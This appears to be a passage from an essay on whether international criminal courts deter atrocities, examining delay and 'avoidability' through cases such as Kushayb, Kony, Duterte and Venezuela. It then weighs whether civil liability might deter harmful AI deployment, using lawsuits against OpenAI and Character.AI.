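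Charging powerful people also exposes the court to serious retaliation. Besides the American sanctions, some of its officials face Russian arrest warrants. Human Rights Watch (2025) says that the sanctions have also directly targeted some human rights organisations, which help victims to bring evidence. In 2026 a deputy prosecutor had to brief the Security Council on Libya and Darfur by video because the United States had not given her a visa. Sanctions over one case can therefore slow down all the court's other cases, including those against rebels.

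Hungary, which had given notice of its withdrawal, decided in May 2026 to stay, so pressure on the court does not always succeed. Two months later the member states removed Karim Khan, the prosecutor who had applied for the Israeli warrants, over alleged sexual misconduct towards a member of his staff, which he denies. Xinhua's *ICC Prosecutor Karim Khan removed from office over alleged sexual misconduct* (2026) reports that 82 of the 125 member states voted to remove him, and NPR's *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026) notes that no chief prosecutor had ever lost the job this way. Although the vote concerned his conduct and not his cases, it leaves his successor to decide how far to pursue leaders whose allies can punish the court, and those leaders will be watching whom the successor pursues next.

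## Delay: how long punishment takes and what that costs

Delay is the time between an act and its legal consequence. Every stage of an international case can take years. Investigations wait for jurisdiction, money and access to witnesses, arrests wait for governments, and the time from custody to verdict depends mostly on the court. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant in 2005 that nobody has carried out, and Khan's successor as prosecutor will inherit it.

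### Four cases

The table shows how many years each stage took for four suspects, counting from the earliest crimes the prosecutors charged.

| Suspect | Crime to investigation | Investigation to warrant | Warrant to custody | Custody to trial verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali Kushayb (Darfur) | 1.8 | 1.9 | 13.1 | 5.3 | 22 |
| Joseph Kony (Uganda) | 2.1 | 0.9 | 21.4 so far | none yet | 24 so far |
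| Rodrigo Duterte (Philippines) | about 8 | 3.5 | 5 days | at least 2.8 | at least 14 |
| Radovan Karadžić (Bosnia) | about 3 for both stages | (see left) | 13.0 | 7.7 | about 24 |

These famous cases are not a random sample, since a long hunt helps make a case famous. But long hunts are common, and the ICC listed 32 suspects as still at large in late 2025.

Kushayb's crimes took place between August 2003 and April 2004. According to the ICC's *The Prosecutor v. Ali Muhammad Ali Abd–Al-Rahman* (2023), which uses his legal name, the prosecutor opened the Darfur investigation in June 2005 and judges issued his warrant in April 2007. Human Rights Watch's *Darfur* links him to the destruction of the town of Abu Jeradil and nearby villages in 2013, six years after the warrant. The case did not move in court until he gave himself up in the Central African Republic in June 2020, thirteen years after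 the warrant, and his trial opened 22 months later. The ICC's *Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman (‘Ali Kushayb’) Sentenced to 20 Years of Imprisonment* (2025) reports that the judges convicted him on 27 counts in October 2025 and sentenced him to 20 years that December. His time in detention counts towards the sentence, so if it stands after appeal he will leave prison in 2040, aged about 90.

Joseph Kony was one of five leaders of the Lord's Resistance Army named in the International Criminal Court's first warrants, in July 2005. Three of the five have since died. Dominic Ongwen surrendered in 2015 and is serving 25 years. Kony is still free. In November 2022 the prosecutor asked to hold the hearing on his charges without him, partly in the hope of reviving the search, and the judges confirmed 39 charges three years later. The Rome Statute does not allow the court to try him while he is absent.

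Karadžić hid for thirteen years after his first indictment, until Serbian authorities arrested him in Belgrade in July 2008. Even with him in custody, the case took more than ten years to finish. The IRMCT's *KARADŽIĆ, Radovan (MICT-13-55-ES)* lists 499 trial days and 586 witnesses. Karadžić represented himself. Closing arguments ended in October 2014, and the judges delivered their verdict 17 months later. The appeal took three more years and ended in March 2019 with a life sentence, almost 27 years after the Bosnian war began.

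Duterte's arrest was fast, but the rest of his case has been slow. He reached The Hague five days after the judges signed his warrant, which the human rights federation FIDH (2025) took as proof that justice moves fast when states cooperate. But the preliminary examination had run for more than three years before the prosecutor asked to investigate. Two months after the judges agreed, the Philippine government asked the court to leave the matter to national authorities, and the resulting dispute over complementarity delayed the case by about 20 months, until July 2023. Yet Human Rights Watch (2026) counts only nine police officers convicted in the Philippines over the whole "war on drugs". Duterte's lawyers then argued that he was mentally unfit, which delayed the hearing on the charges by five months. The Straits Times (*Ex-Philippine leader Duterte faces ICC murder trial*, 2026) expects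 no verdict before 2028, when he will turn 83.

The eight years in the table start in 2013, when the earliest killings in the charges took place and Duterte was a city mayor. Counting from 2016, when he became president, would give five years.

### Why delay might weaken the threat

The usual argument starts from the discounting in Becker's formula. Kushayb lost his freedom when he surrendered, so the relevant delay is the 17 years from his first crimes to his arrest, rather than the 22 years to his conviction. Someone who discounts the future at 10% a year gives a prison term 17 years away about 20% of the weight of one that starts today. A militia leader may also expect to be dead by then, and if he thinks he has a one in ten chance of dying each year, the weight drops to about 3%.

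Those rates are guesses, and nobody has measured how warlords discount the future. But the deaths of three of the first five Ugandan suspects suggest that the second guess is not absurd. They also show that long delays make punishment less certain, because a suspect who stays free long enough may never face trial. Suspects can also die after arrest but before a verdict, as Slobodan Milošević did in his cell in 2006, four years into his trial.

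Delay also matters because leaders change. The people who most need to see a punishment are those now deciding whether to kill, and by the time a verdict comes they may be a new generation. On 26 October 2025, twenty days after Kushayb's conviction, the Rapid Support Forces, which grew out of Kushayb's Janjaweed, captured the Darfur city of El Fasher and killed civilians in large numbers. The verdict on crimes from 2003 evidently did not stop them, but delay was not the only reason, because the court had not publicly charged any of the group's leaders by then.

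The Philippines provides similar evidence about an arrest. According to Human Rights Watch, police and unidentified attackers killed 271 people in drug-war incidents in 2025, the year Duterte was arrested and taken to The Hague. They had killed more than 1,000 since he left office in mid-2022, so 2025 was roughly an average year. An arrest in 2018, when the same officers were still working for him, might have frightened them more.

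Delay makes convictions less likely, because witnesses forget, move away or die. The public may also lose the connection between the crime and the punishment. A twenty-year-old Sudanese fighter in 2025 had not been born when Kushayb committed the crimes the judges described.

Dancy argues that sentences come too late to deter and so work mainly by condemning the crime. He notes that ICC judges have themselves put the inevitability of a sentence above its severity. His argument fits the Yugoslav tribunal, which convicted most of the people it tried, so a conviction was not much of a surprise once NATO was arresting suspects. It fits the ICC less well, because an arrest there leaves the outcome open. Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire, spent more than seven years in custody before the judges acquitted him in 2019. When acquittals are that prominent, other leaders learn something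 new about their own chances from a conviction. Dancy is probably right that sentences come late, but lateness alone doesn't make them irrelevant to a calculating person.

### A threat with no time limit

Delay may weaken deterrence less than it seems to, because Article 29 of the Rome Statute exempts the court's crimes from any statute of limitations. A president who orders a massacre today may be safe while he controls the police, but he has to consider the risk of prosecution in every year after he loses office, and he does not know when he will lose it.

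This makes a difference to the arithmetic. Suppose prison would cost a leader 100, he discounts at 10% a year, and his successors would arrest him as soon as he fell. If he were certain to fall in exactly ten years, the threat would be worth 39 to him today. Now suppose instead that he has a 10% chance of falling each year. The average wait is still ten years, but the threat is worth 50, because the arrest might come next year. In general it is worth

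S × h / (h + r)

where S is the cost of punishment, h the yearly chance of losing power and r the discount rate. (The formula adds up the chance of falling in each future year, discounted back to the present.) A leader with a 30% yearly chance of falling faces a cost of 75, and a secure one with a 2% chance faces about 17. So an open-ended threat could still trouble a shaky ruler, and barely touch a dictator with a loyal army.

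This calculation is weak because it assumes that a ruler who loses power will be arrested. According to The Straits Times, Duterte is only the second former national leader, after Gbagbo, to appear at the ICC over crimes allegedly committed in power. If one in ten fallen leaders is arrested, the insecure ruler's expected punishment drops from 75 to 7.5.

Some signs suggest that leaders do think this way. Dancy mentions Mahinda Rajapaksa, who repeatedly spoke out against the ICC after losing Sri Lanka's 2015 presidential election and may have feared trial over the final campaign against the Tamil Tiger rebels in 2009. Kushayb surrendered about a year after al-Bashir, his protector, fell. But both men were worrying about crimes they had already committed. Fear of trial deters only if it comes early enough to prevent crimes, and any fear Rajapaksa felt in 2015 came too late to protect the civilians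 who died in 2009.

### What criminologists know about speed

Tyler's review for NSI ranked the swiftness of punishment second only to its certainty, but the evidence for swiftness is much thinner than that ranking suggests. *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, a study of police areas in England and Wales by Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, notes that researchers only occasionally include swiftness in their studies.

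One of the best tests of delayed punishment concerns speeding tickets. In *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (2024), Dušek and Traxler studied drivers caught by automatic cameras. When the cameras were new, administrative problems delayed tickets by up to three months. Later, the researchers randomly assigned tickets to go out quickly or late, so the two groups of drivers were otherwise alike.

Drivers who got a ticket four or more weeks after the offence were 7% to 9% less likely to pay on time, but the delay made no reliable difference to how fast they drove afterwards. Tickets made people slow down immediately and for a long time. Experts whom the researchers asked to predict the results correctly predicted the effect on payment but not on speeding.

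Dušek and Traxler attribute this to learning. A driver learns from a ticket that the cameras work, whether it arrives in week one or week six. Swift tickets still had a large benefit, which they call mechanical, because drivers who got a ticket sooner slowed down sooner. The destruction of Abu Jeradil was the same kind of harm from delay, on a terrible scale. An early arrest would have kept Kushayb from being there in 2013, even if it had deterred nobody else in Darfur.

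In a laboratory experiment, Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues separately varied the time until people learned whether they would be punished and the time until the punishment itself. Immediate punishment and the longest delay both deterred well, while the delays in between deterred less. One possible reason is that people dislike waiting under the threat of punishment, which would support the argument about leaders who fear losing office.

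This evidence is too weak to settle how much delay reduces deterrence by international courts. Researchers can randomly delay a small penalty in a lab or a speeding fine by some weeks, but they cannot randomly assign war crimes suspects to wait five or twenty years for punishment. The speeding study also measured whether punished people reoffended, while the courts mostly hope to influence people they have not caught. The research does undermine the claim that slow punishment must deter much less. The worry that the ICC's delays let suspects die or go on killing is better supported.

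### A lawsuit and six models

Civil cases against AI companies are faster than international criminal cases, but the companies also move faster. On 3 May 2023, a journalist asked OpenAI's ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it produced a false claim that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in June. On 19 May 2025, just over two years after the false answer, a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

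In those two years OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3, about one major model every four months. In May 2023 ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI had removed both from ChatGPT by the time of the ruling, though it had removed GPT-4 less than three weeks earlier.

At 10% a year, a two-year wait reduces the weight of a penalty by only about 17%, so discounting is not the main problem here. If Walters had won, a trial over damages and an appeal would have lengthened the wait, but probably not to anything like Kushayb's 17 years. A company also can't grow old or die in hiding, as a suspect can, and it can still owe damages after everyone who approved the product has left.

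The more serious problem with delay is that a developer makes several release decisions before a court rules on whether the first was lawful. OpenAI could not learn from the Walters ruling how careful it had to be with GPT-4o, because it had released the model a year earlier. If a model is dangerous, its users also remain exposed during the litigation, and the harm grows with the number of users.

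Civil claims also expire. Georgia gives a victim of defamation one year to sue, and if no one has sued by then, the developer no longer has to worry about liability for a particular AI answer. Crimes under the Rome Statute have no time limit, so Duterte could be prosecuted for killings in Davao for the rest of his life.

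## Avoidability: when a threat of trial makes suspects hold on

A president who risks prosecution for the rest of his life has two ways to stay out of The Hague. He can behave well enough that the ICC never charges him, or he can keep power, and with it control of the police who would have to arrest him. Avoidability is whether the first way is still open, in other words whether a person under threat can still escape punishment by behaving better. Some researchers argue that once it closes, the threat of trial gives a leader a reason to keep power by any means. The argument has five premises:

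1. Fear of trial restrains a leader only if restraint lowers his chance of going on trial.
2. Early in a case it does, because the prosecutor may decide not to investigate or may leave the matter to national courts.
3. Once the court has charged him over past crimes, restraint no longer helps him, because he cannot undo them.
4. The court cannot arrest a leader who controls the police, so he is safe while he keeps power.
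5. Violence can help him keep it.

Becker's formula assumes that a person who doesn't commit the crime faces no punishment. A leader who is already guilty risks punishment either way, so only the increase in expected punishment from his next crime can deter him.

Suppose a president counts a trial as a loss of 100. Before any charges, his chance of trial is 30% if he keeps killing opponents and 10% if he stops, so stopping is worth 20 to him. Once the court charges him, he has a 60% chance of trial if he loses power, however he behaves, and none if he keeps it. A crackdown would raise his chance of keeping power from 50% to 80%, cutting his overall chance of trial from 30% to 12%. The crackdown is therefore worth 18 to him, an incentive he would not have without the court.

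Restraint can still help a leader after he is charged. If he goes on killing, he gives the prosecutor grounds for new charges and may get a longer sentence, although longer sentences have done little to deter ordinary criminals. He can also lose foreign money or the loyalty of his army. The argument that charges remove the incentive for restraint is also about leaders, whereas an officer who has not been charged may still avoid trial by refusing to shoot.

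### Venezuela

Alleyne and Morales-Arilla (2026), in *Effective Threat, Ineffective Action*, tested the argument on Venezuela under President Nicolás Maduro, whose security forces killed large numbers of people although there was no civil war. On 27 September 2018, six countries in the Americas referred Venezuela to the ICC. This was the first time member states had referred another country over crimes committed entirely inside it. On 14 December 2020, the prosecutor found that crimes against humanity had probably taken place there since April 2017. Alleyne and Morales-Arilla treat the referral as a threat that the government could still escape. They think the government no longer believed it could escape by the time of the finding.

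Their data come from a Venezuelan monitoring project that recorded 14,590 killings by security forces between 2016 and 2024. They separated the national forces, which answered to the president and so were most exposed to the ICC, from local forces under regional authorities.

Their method, *regression discontinuity*, tests for a sudden jump at a cutoff. Suppose a school gives a scholarship to every pupil who scores 80 or more in a test. Pupils who scored 79 and 80 are nearly alike, so if those who scored 80 do much better a year later, the scholarship is the likely reason. In Venezuela the cutoff was a date, so the researchers fitted one straight line to the weekly killings before it and another to those after it, then measured the gap between the lines on that date. A steady decline that had begun earlier would not count as an effect, because the first line would already include it.

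The table shows the weekly killings that the earlier line predicts at each date, and the gap between the lines. The ranges are calculated from the standard errors.

| Event | Forces | Killings a week predicted | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral, 2018 | National | 35.9 | −11.3 | −20.7 to −2.0 |
| Referral, 2018 | Local | 2.7 | +0.4 | −3.8 to +4.6 |
| Prosecutor's finding, 2020 | National | 6.8 | +2.8 | −3.2 to +8.9 |
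| Prosecutor's finding, 2020 | Local | 9.1 | +6.3 | −0.1 to +12.7 |

Killings by national forces fell by about 32% at the referral, and nothing else in the table is significant at the 5% level. Alleyne and Morales-Arilla attribute the difference to what happened in between. In January 2019 the opposition leader Juan Guaidó took an oath as interim president, and the government responded with mass arrests and more police operations. They argue that once the government had chosen to survive by force, it expected a trial only if it fell from power, so it gained nothing from restraint.

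The result for 2020 can't support so strong a conclusion. By then the national forces were killing about 7 people a week, down from 36. Another fall of 32% would have meant about two fewer deaths a week, which is well inside the range in the table. Even if the finding had the same proportional effect as the referral, the method would probably have missed it. The earlier drop also fits poorly with the idea that the government had given up on restraint, unless it had switched to arrests and other kinds of repression. The comparison with local forces has a similar flaw, because a 32% fall in 2018 would have prevented less than one death a week.

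The fall after the referral is better evidence, but it is not secure either. The estimate uses 37 weeks on each side of the date, so the later period runs into June 2019 and includes months of the Guaidó crisis. When the researchers dropped everything after 2018, they had nine weeks left, and the estimated fall of 41% was no longer statistically significant. They also ran the test on two false dates, six months before and six months after the referral, and neither gave a significant result, as they had hoped. But at the later date the estimate was a rise of 12 killings a week, slightly larger than the fall they attribute to the ICC, so the weekly numbers may change by that much for other reasons.

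Other events could explain a fall in September 2018. The UN Human Rights Council passed its first resolution on Venezuela on the same day as the referral. The ICC's prosecutor had already opened a preliminary examination that February, so the referral was not the government's first warning. If police or journalists became more reluctant to report deaths, the monitoring project's count would fall even if killings did not. The project's figures just before the referral imply about 2,100 killings a year, well below the UN human rights office's figure of 5,287 killings officially attributed to "resistance to authority" in 2018.

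### Libya and the men below the leader

The political scientist Courtney Hillebrecht studied Libya in 2011 on an even shorter timescale, modelling violence against civilians day by day and adjusting for fighting between the government, the rebels and NATO. Violence fell after the ICC's statements and warrants, and according to Dancy the effect was immediate. According to Just Security, even press releases were followed by significant drops.

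If the avoidability argument is right, the warrants should have had the opposite effect. Judges issued them in June 2011 for Muammar Gaddafi, one of his sons and his intelligence chief. Gaddafi did hold on, and rebels killed him that October. But the warrants left thousands of officers uncharged, and those officers could still hope to avoid trial by showing restraint. Alleyne and Morales-Arilla suggest that the decline in Venezuela may also have come from officers worried about their own liability, rather than from an order by Maduro.

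Daily data can show that violence dropped after an announcement, but commanders may have paused only until media attention faded. James Meernik, using the same database, found that lethal repression of human rights protests rose over time in several countries under ICC investigation.

Miller (2023), in *Without an army*, studied armed groups linked to people whom the ICC had indicted, comparing each group with a weighted mix of others. Attacks on civilians fell substantially after an indictment, then returned to their old level when the indicted person faced sustained punishment. Miller attributes this pattern to the groups' belief, often mistaken, that the pressure would ease if they behaved, which he calls *assurance*.

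Miller's finding suggests that avoidability depends more on what suspects believe than on the legal stage of the case. A group may stay hopeful after an indictment, or lose hope long before one. He concludes that the ICC could save lives by offering plea bargains, as prosecutors do with organised crime. Plea bargains would give suspects a real way out, but would also mean lighter punishment for people accused of atrocities.

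### Wars that last longer

A threat of trial might save civilians but also prolong a war. *The (In)compatibility of Peace and Justice?* (Prorok, 2017) examined every pairing of a government and a rebel group at war between 2002 and 2013, across 48 countries. Wars were significantly less likely to end when the ICC was actively involved, but only where leaders faced a relatively low risk of punishment at home.

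Peace talks were dangerous for leaders even before the ICC. Assassins killed the Iranian Kurdish leader Abdul Rahman Ghassemlou during talks with Iran's government in 1989, and in 2001 a Burundian rebel group sacked its leader, Cosan Kabura, for negotiating. The ICC adds to the danger, because a mediator might hand over a wanted leader. It also makes an amnesty less valuable, because a government can't promise its former enemies that the ICC won't prosecute them.

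The effect disappears when leaders risk severe punishment at home. Prorok, writing for Just Security, explains that national enemies may execute or torture a defeated leader, while the ICC has no death penalty and gives defendants a fair trial. A leader who expects to be executed if he loses already has reason to fight on, and the threat of an ICC trial adds little. The ICC may even help to end a war by offering him a safer alternative. Her examples are Bosco Ntaganda and Ali Kushayb, who surrendered when enemies at home had become the greater danger and ICC custody was probably their safest option.

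The ICC tends to enter wars that are hard to end, which would produce the same pattern even if the court had no effect. Prorok tried to adjust for this and still found the pattern. But the court had opened investigations in only eight countries by the end of 2013, so a few wars that were especially hard to end could strongly influence the result.

Daniel Krcmaric's book *The Justice Dilemma* (2020) is about national leaders who would once have retired abroad. In 2003 Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, gave up power and moved to Nigeria, which helped end his country's civil war. A UN-backed court in Sierra Leone had already indicted him. Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and he is now serving a 50-year sentence. Any leader who followed the case learned that exile was no longer safe. According to Alleyne and Morales-Arilla, Krcmaric shows that leaders responsible for atrocities fight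 longer because they lack a good exit, but also that the prospect of having no good exit may deter others from committing atrocities.

Losing the option of exile gives leaders who have committed no crimes a new reason not to commit them, but it gives guilty leaders a new reason to stay in office. It is very hard to measure which effect is larger, because we can observe the wars that guilty leaders prolong but not the massacres that other leaders decided against.

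Kim, in *The Double Bind of International Justice*, applies the idea to rebels with bases abroad, which more than half of rebel groups have. They may face prosecution in their home country, in the country that hosts them, in both or in neither. If they risk prosecution only in the host country, they have a reason to go home and make peace. If they risk it in both, they have nowhere to go, and Kim expects them to fight on but kill fewer civilians to avoid attention.

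Kim measured how likely a war was to end at any given time. Compared with wars where neither country had ratified the Rome Statute, this likelihood was about 3.4 times as high if only the home country had ratified, 2.5 times as high if only the host had, and 0.86 times as high if both had. Kim concludes that two threats together prolong wars. But 0.86 is close to 1, so wars lasted about as long when both countries had joined as when neither had. They were shorter when only one had joined.

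The results for civilians are weaker. When the home country had ratified, the host country's ratification was associated with about 147 fewer civilians killed by rebels each year, but the 95% range runs from 3 to 291 fewer. When the ICC was investigating in the home country and the host country was also trying foreigners, the estimate was 165 fewer deaths, with a range from 382 fewer to 52 more.

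Kim and Prorok also disagree. Among the rebels Kim studied, an ICC investigation at home, without trials abroad, was associated with shorter wars. Differences between the samples probably explain part of the disagreement. Kim's data start in 1946, more than half a century before the court opened, and leave out rebels who stayed in their own country. Wars in the 1960s may have lasted longer for reasons unrelated to international law, such as support from the superpowers.

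### The Uganda talks

Uganda is the usual example of a peace that the ICC prevented. In May 2006, ten months after the warrants for Joseph Kony and his fellow leaders, President Museveni offered the Lord's Resistance Army an amnesty in return for peace. An ICC spokesperson replied that Uganda was obliged to help arrest the wanted men. Talks began that summer in Juba, in what is now South Sudan. The rebels repeatedly demanded that the ICC drop the case, and proposed traditional justice ceremonies that would have kept them out of prison. In April 2008 Kony did not appear to sign the peace agreement, which Just Security attributes to his fear of arrest. Uganda's army attacked his camps in Congo that December, and his fighters killed hundreds of villagers over the following weeks.

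The warrants may also have helped to bring the rebels to Juba. Dancy cites evidence that the prospect of trial in The Hague had weighed heavily on Kony since 2004. If so, the threat pushed him towards a settlement while he hoped that one would free him from the warrants, and away from it when he realised that it would not. The avoidability argument predicts this pattern, and Miller uses Uganda as one of his two examples of assurance.

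But Kony had other reasons for both decisions. Sudan had been cutting back its support for him, which made talks more attractive. An earlier round had collapsed in 1994, eight years before the ICC opened, and he may never have intended to sign.

### Trials at home as a way out

Under complementarity, genuine trials at home can keep the ICC out, so negotiators have something to offer besides amnesty. Genevieve Bates studied all 832 peace agreements signed in civil conflicts between 2002 and 2019, according to Saki's summary for the American Political Science Association. Agreements were about seven times more likely to promise domestic trials, or at least rule out amnesty for the worst crimes, if the ICC had opened a preliminary examination or investigation. The same was true if it had also issued warrants.

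These are only promises of trials. Bates says that some began as "window dressing" to keep the ICC away, though she found that they could later lead to real action. The court also gets involved where the crimes are worst, and victims there may demand trials even without its involvement. Still, warrants did not make the promises rarer. Negotiators apparently thought a national trial was worth offering even after the ICC had named suspects, so suspects may be able to avoid an ICC trial for longer than the Venezuelan study assumes.

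The arrangement worked better in Colombia than in Uganda. The ICC's prosecutor kept a preliminary examination open there from 2004 to 2021 without starting an investigation. Jo, Simmons and Radtke argue that the examination created social pressure that improved the warring parties' behaviour. It also complicated the talks with the FARC, the largest rebel group, by ruling out a general amnesty. The government and the FARC signed a peace agreement in 2016 that set up a special national court. Under its rules, people who fully confess to grave crimes spend five to eight years under restrictions and do work that benefits victims, instead of going to prison. The prosecutor then closed the examination on the understanding that Colombia would continue the trials.

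A FARC commander could therefore stay out of The Hague by confessing, while the ICC had accepted no equivalent option for Kony. The Colombian deal was surely easier to design because the ICC had issued no warrants there. But Colombia also had working courts, and years of fighting had weakened the FARC, so we can't tell from this contrast how much avoidability contributed.

### Do courts provoke the crimes they punish?

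Ku and Nzelibe (2006), in *Do International Criminal Tribunals Deter or Exacerbate Humanitarian Atrocities?*, were early to argue that international trials would do little good and some harm. As a proxy for the people international courts pursue, they collected the fates of 785 people who took part in coups or coup plots in Africa between 1955 and 2003. Of these, 28% were executed, murdered or died in prison, and another 19% were imprisoned. Among those involved in failed coups, 35% died in one of these ways. Ku and Nzelibe conclude that a possible prison term in The Hague adds almost nothing to such risks.

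The figures overstate the danger a little, because when participants in one coup met different fates, Ku and Nzelibe recorded the worst. Only 1% of the people behind successful coups, who went on to rule, died this way. But the main problem is that a failed coup plotter dies for losing, whether or not he has massacred anyone. Sparing villagers reduces that risk only if it helps him win. A smaller penalty that depends on how he treats civilians could therefore influence him in a way that the larger one does not.

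Ku and Nzelibe accept that trials might deter one kind of leader, who is safe at home because his country cannot make peace without him. They think the harm from prosecuting him would outweigh the benefit of deterrence, since he could undo the peace. They also expect politicians in weak states to rely on international courts instead of building institutions that would restrain killers at home. Dancy and Montal found that national prosecutions increased after ICC investigations, which counts against this last prediction.

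Mégret (2021), in *The anti-deterrence hypothesis*, describes several ways international justice could encourage crime. Suspects may commit further violence, flawed trials may expose the weakness of the courts and cause a backlash, and the public may come to admire the accused as outlaws. According to Dancy, for example, publicity from the Yugoslav tribunal helped Radovan Karadžić and the Serbian nationalist Vojislav Šešelj build a following. Mégret does not claim to know how large these effects are.

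Jo and Simmons, who defend the courts, find it odd to call the ICC too weak to deter anyone and then blame it for frightening leaders into fighting on. This is a good point against critics who say both things about the same person at the same time. But the avoidability argument depends only on a court being a serious danger to a president once he loses power, which is possible even if the court is too weak to arrest him in office.

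In *Are International Criminal Tribunals a Disincentive to Peace?*, Akhavan argues that the self-described realists have failed to prove their case, but he also criticises "judicial romantics" who ignore the difficulty of prosecuting leaders still in power. Even the most sceptical contributors to an openDemocracy debate offered no evidence that the ICC's net effect was negative. McAllister's study of African wars found no link between ICC activity and more killing of civilians. These replies concern average effects, which can hide a few leaders whom the court made more dangerous. Omar al-Bashir expelled aid organisations from Sudan after his first warrant and stayed in power for ten more years, until his own army removed him.

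## Does the evidence carry over from war crimes to AI?

Omar al-Bashir could defy the ICC for ten years because he had an army between himself and the judges. No AI company has one, and if it refuses to pay damages, a court can seize its money. It is tempting to conclude that liability should work better on AI companies than prosecution has worked on presidents. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

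1. The threat of trial restrained some leaders, chiefly where punishment was believable, where they had something else to lose (such as foreign aid), and where behaving better could still keep them out of court.
2. AI developers and deployers meet those conditions at least as well as the leaders did.
3. A threat that restrains leaders from killing civilians will, under the same conditions, restrain companies from deploying harmful AI.
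4. Therefore liability will deter harmful AI deployment.

The evidence that international courts deter leaders is modest. It comes mainly from a short war in Macedonia, a drop in killings by Venezuela's national forces, and governments that joined the ICC while relying on donors, and each has rival explanations. The modest evidence is a weak argument against AI liability, because the courts failed most clearly where nobody would make arrests, and a company's home courts rarely have that problem. It is more doubtful that companies meet the conditions for deterrence, and that what deters massacres also deters the release of faulty software.

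### Addresses, assets and reputations

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states announced separate lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also describes five suits by private plaintiffs. None of these suits required a foreign government to find or arrest anyone before it could be filed.

Getting a company into court does not make punishment likely, though. OpenAI won the case Mark Walters brought over a false answer. Criminal convictions are rare even in the United States, which has millions of companies. According to Public Citizen's *FY 2024 Enforcement Report* (2025), federal prosecutors succeeded against only 80 corporations in 2024, the fewest in three decades.

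Companies seem to weigh the risk of being held liable. The best evidence comes from insurance that protects directors and executives when shareholders sue them. *Does Tort Deter?* (van Rooij and Brownlee, 2021), a survey of earlier reviews, describes seven studies in which companies with this insurance took more risks. They overpaid when buying other firms, for example, and had to correct their published earnings more often. Of the seven areas of civil liability surveyed, this was the only one with clear evidence that liability changes behaviour. Even here, the link may arise partly because executives who expect trouble buy more insurance. Shareholders are also better at noticing their losses and hiring lawyers than people misled by a chatbot.

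Companies also care about their reputations, and some have changed their products under pressure. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, added safety measures after the conversations described in a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general. OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026 while it faced multiple lawsuits over young people who had been harmed or died, according to *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026). The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but worried parents and legislators were pressing for the same changes. As with Kenya's peaceful election, there are too many possible causes to be very confident that the courts were responsible.

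The claim that companies have assets to lose holds for Google but much less for a start-up. Character.AI, once valued at a billion dollars, declared bankruptcy in October 2026 while facing lawsuits over the deaths of minors and having serious trouble earning revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay *judgment-proof*. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which discusses AI systems that give legal advice, explains that such a company will ignore any liability beyond what it owns.

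Suppose a start-up worth $50 million is about to release a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage. The expected damage is $50 million, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But the owners can lose only the $50 million the company is worth, so their expected loss is $500,000, and they will not spend more than that to remove the risk. The same limit applies to the largest developers if the possible damage exceeds what they are worth. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes cap a company's liability for enormous harms because they consider full liability unfair.

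Insurance would give victims someone to collect from, but it can make the insured careless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that this danger is greater when a policy covers harm to other people. People insured against their own injuries still want to avoid getting hurt. Insurers could require precautions, but van Rooij and Brownlee cite interviews showing that insurers that cover executives against shareholder lawsuits do not monitor how the company behaves.

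### Deterring intent and inducing care

The ICC tries to deter intentional crimes by making commanders fear the consequences. A commander who orders a massacre knows what he is ordering, and he only has to refrain to obey the law. Liability law mostly tries to induce care by getting companies to spend money now to reduce the chance of harm that nobody wants. To avoid hurting people with AI, a company has to find out how its system might do so, decide how much testing is enough and pay for it.

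The threat of liability can prevent unforeseen mistakes only by making a company look for them. To do that, it must influence the people who set the testing budget, long before the product is released. It may therefore have to influence several departments at once, whereas a single general who fears prosecution can call off an attack.

The acceptable amount of harm also differs. No number of massacres is acceptable, but an AI system that misses some tumours may still be worth using if doctors miss more. A threat strong enough to eliminate every error would also eliminate useful products. Medical malpractice law may already have a similar effect. One of the reviews that van Rooij and Brownlee summarise found that limiting the damages patients could win was associated with fewer unnecessary tests and more practising doctors, though another found mixed evidence.

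Harm from AI is also often harder to trace than harm from war crimes. A mass grave is clear evidence of a crime, but a bank's AI system might wrongly refuse loans to thousands of people without any of them learning why. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to their source.

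The line between intent and carelessness is blurrier than this suggests. Arden's vice-president knew about the chatbot's fault when she approved its release. International courts also judge a kind of carelessness, since commanders must take reasonable steps against their troops' crimes. Jean-Pierre Bemba's appeal depended partly on whether his steps had been reasonable, and a negligence court would ask a similar question about Arden's testing. But the studies of international courts measured deliberate killing of civilians, so they offer almost no evidence on whether the duty to take reasonable steps makes commanders supervise their troops better.

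Experiments conflict on whether liability makes people more careful. For *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012) randomly gave more than 700 first-year law students one of four surveys that described the same risky acts under different legal rules. The threat of criminal punishment greatly changed the students' stated willingness to take the risks, but the threat of damages had no significant effect. In *Laws and Norms*, participants chose between actions that benefited them but might cause strangers losses. Liability rules made them more considerate even when enforcement was too weak to make this in their own interest, and strict liability seemed to work better than negligence.

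The second result supports Dancy's view that law works partly by expressing what is wrong. This result is also based on real choices, whereas the students only said what they would do. But the participants were individuals deciding for themselves, with no sales target to meet.

### What has deterred other companies

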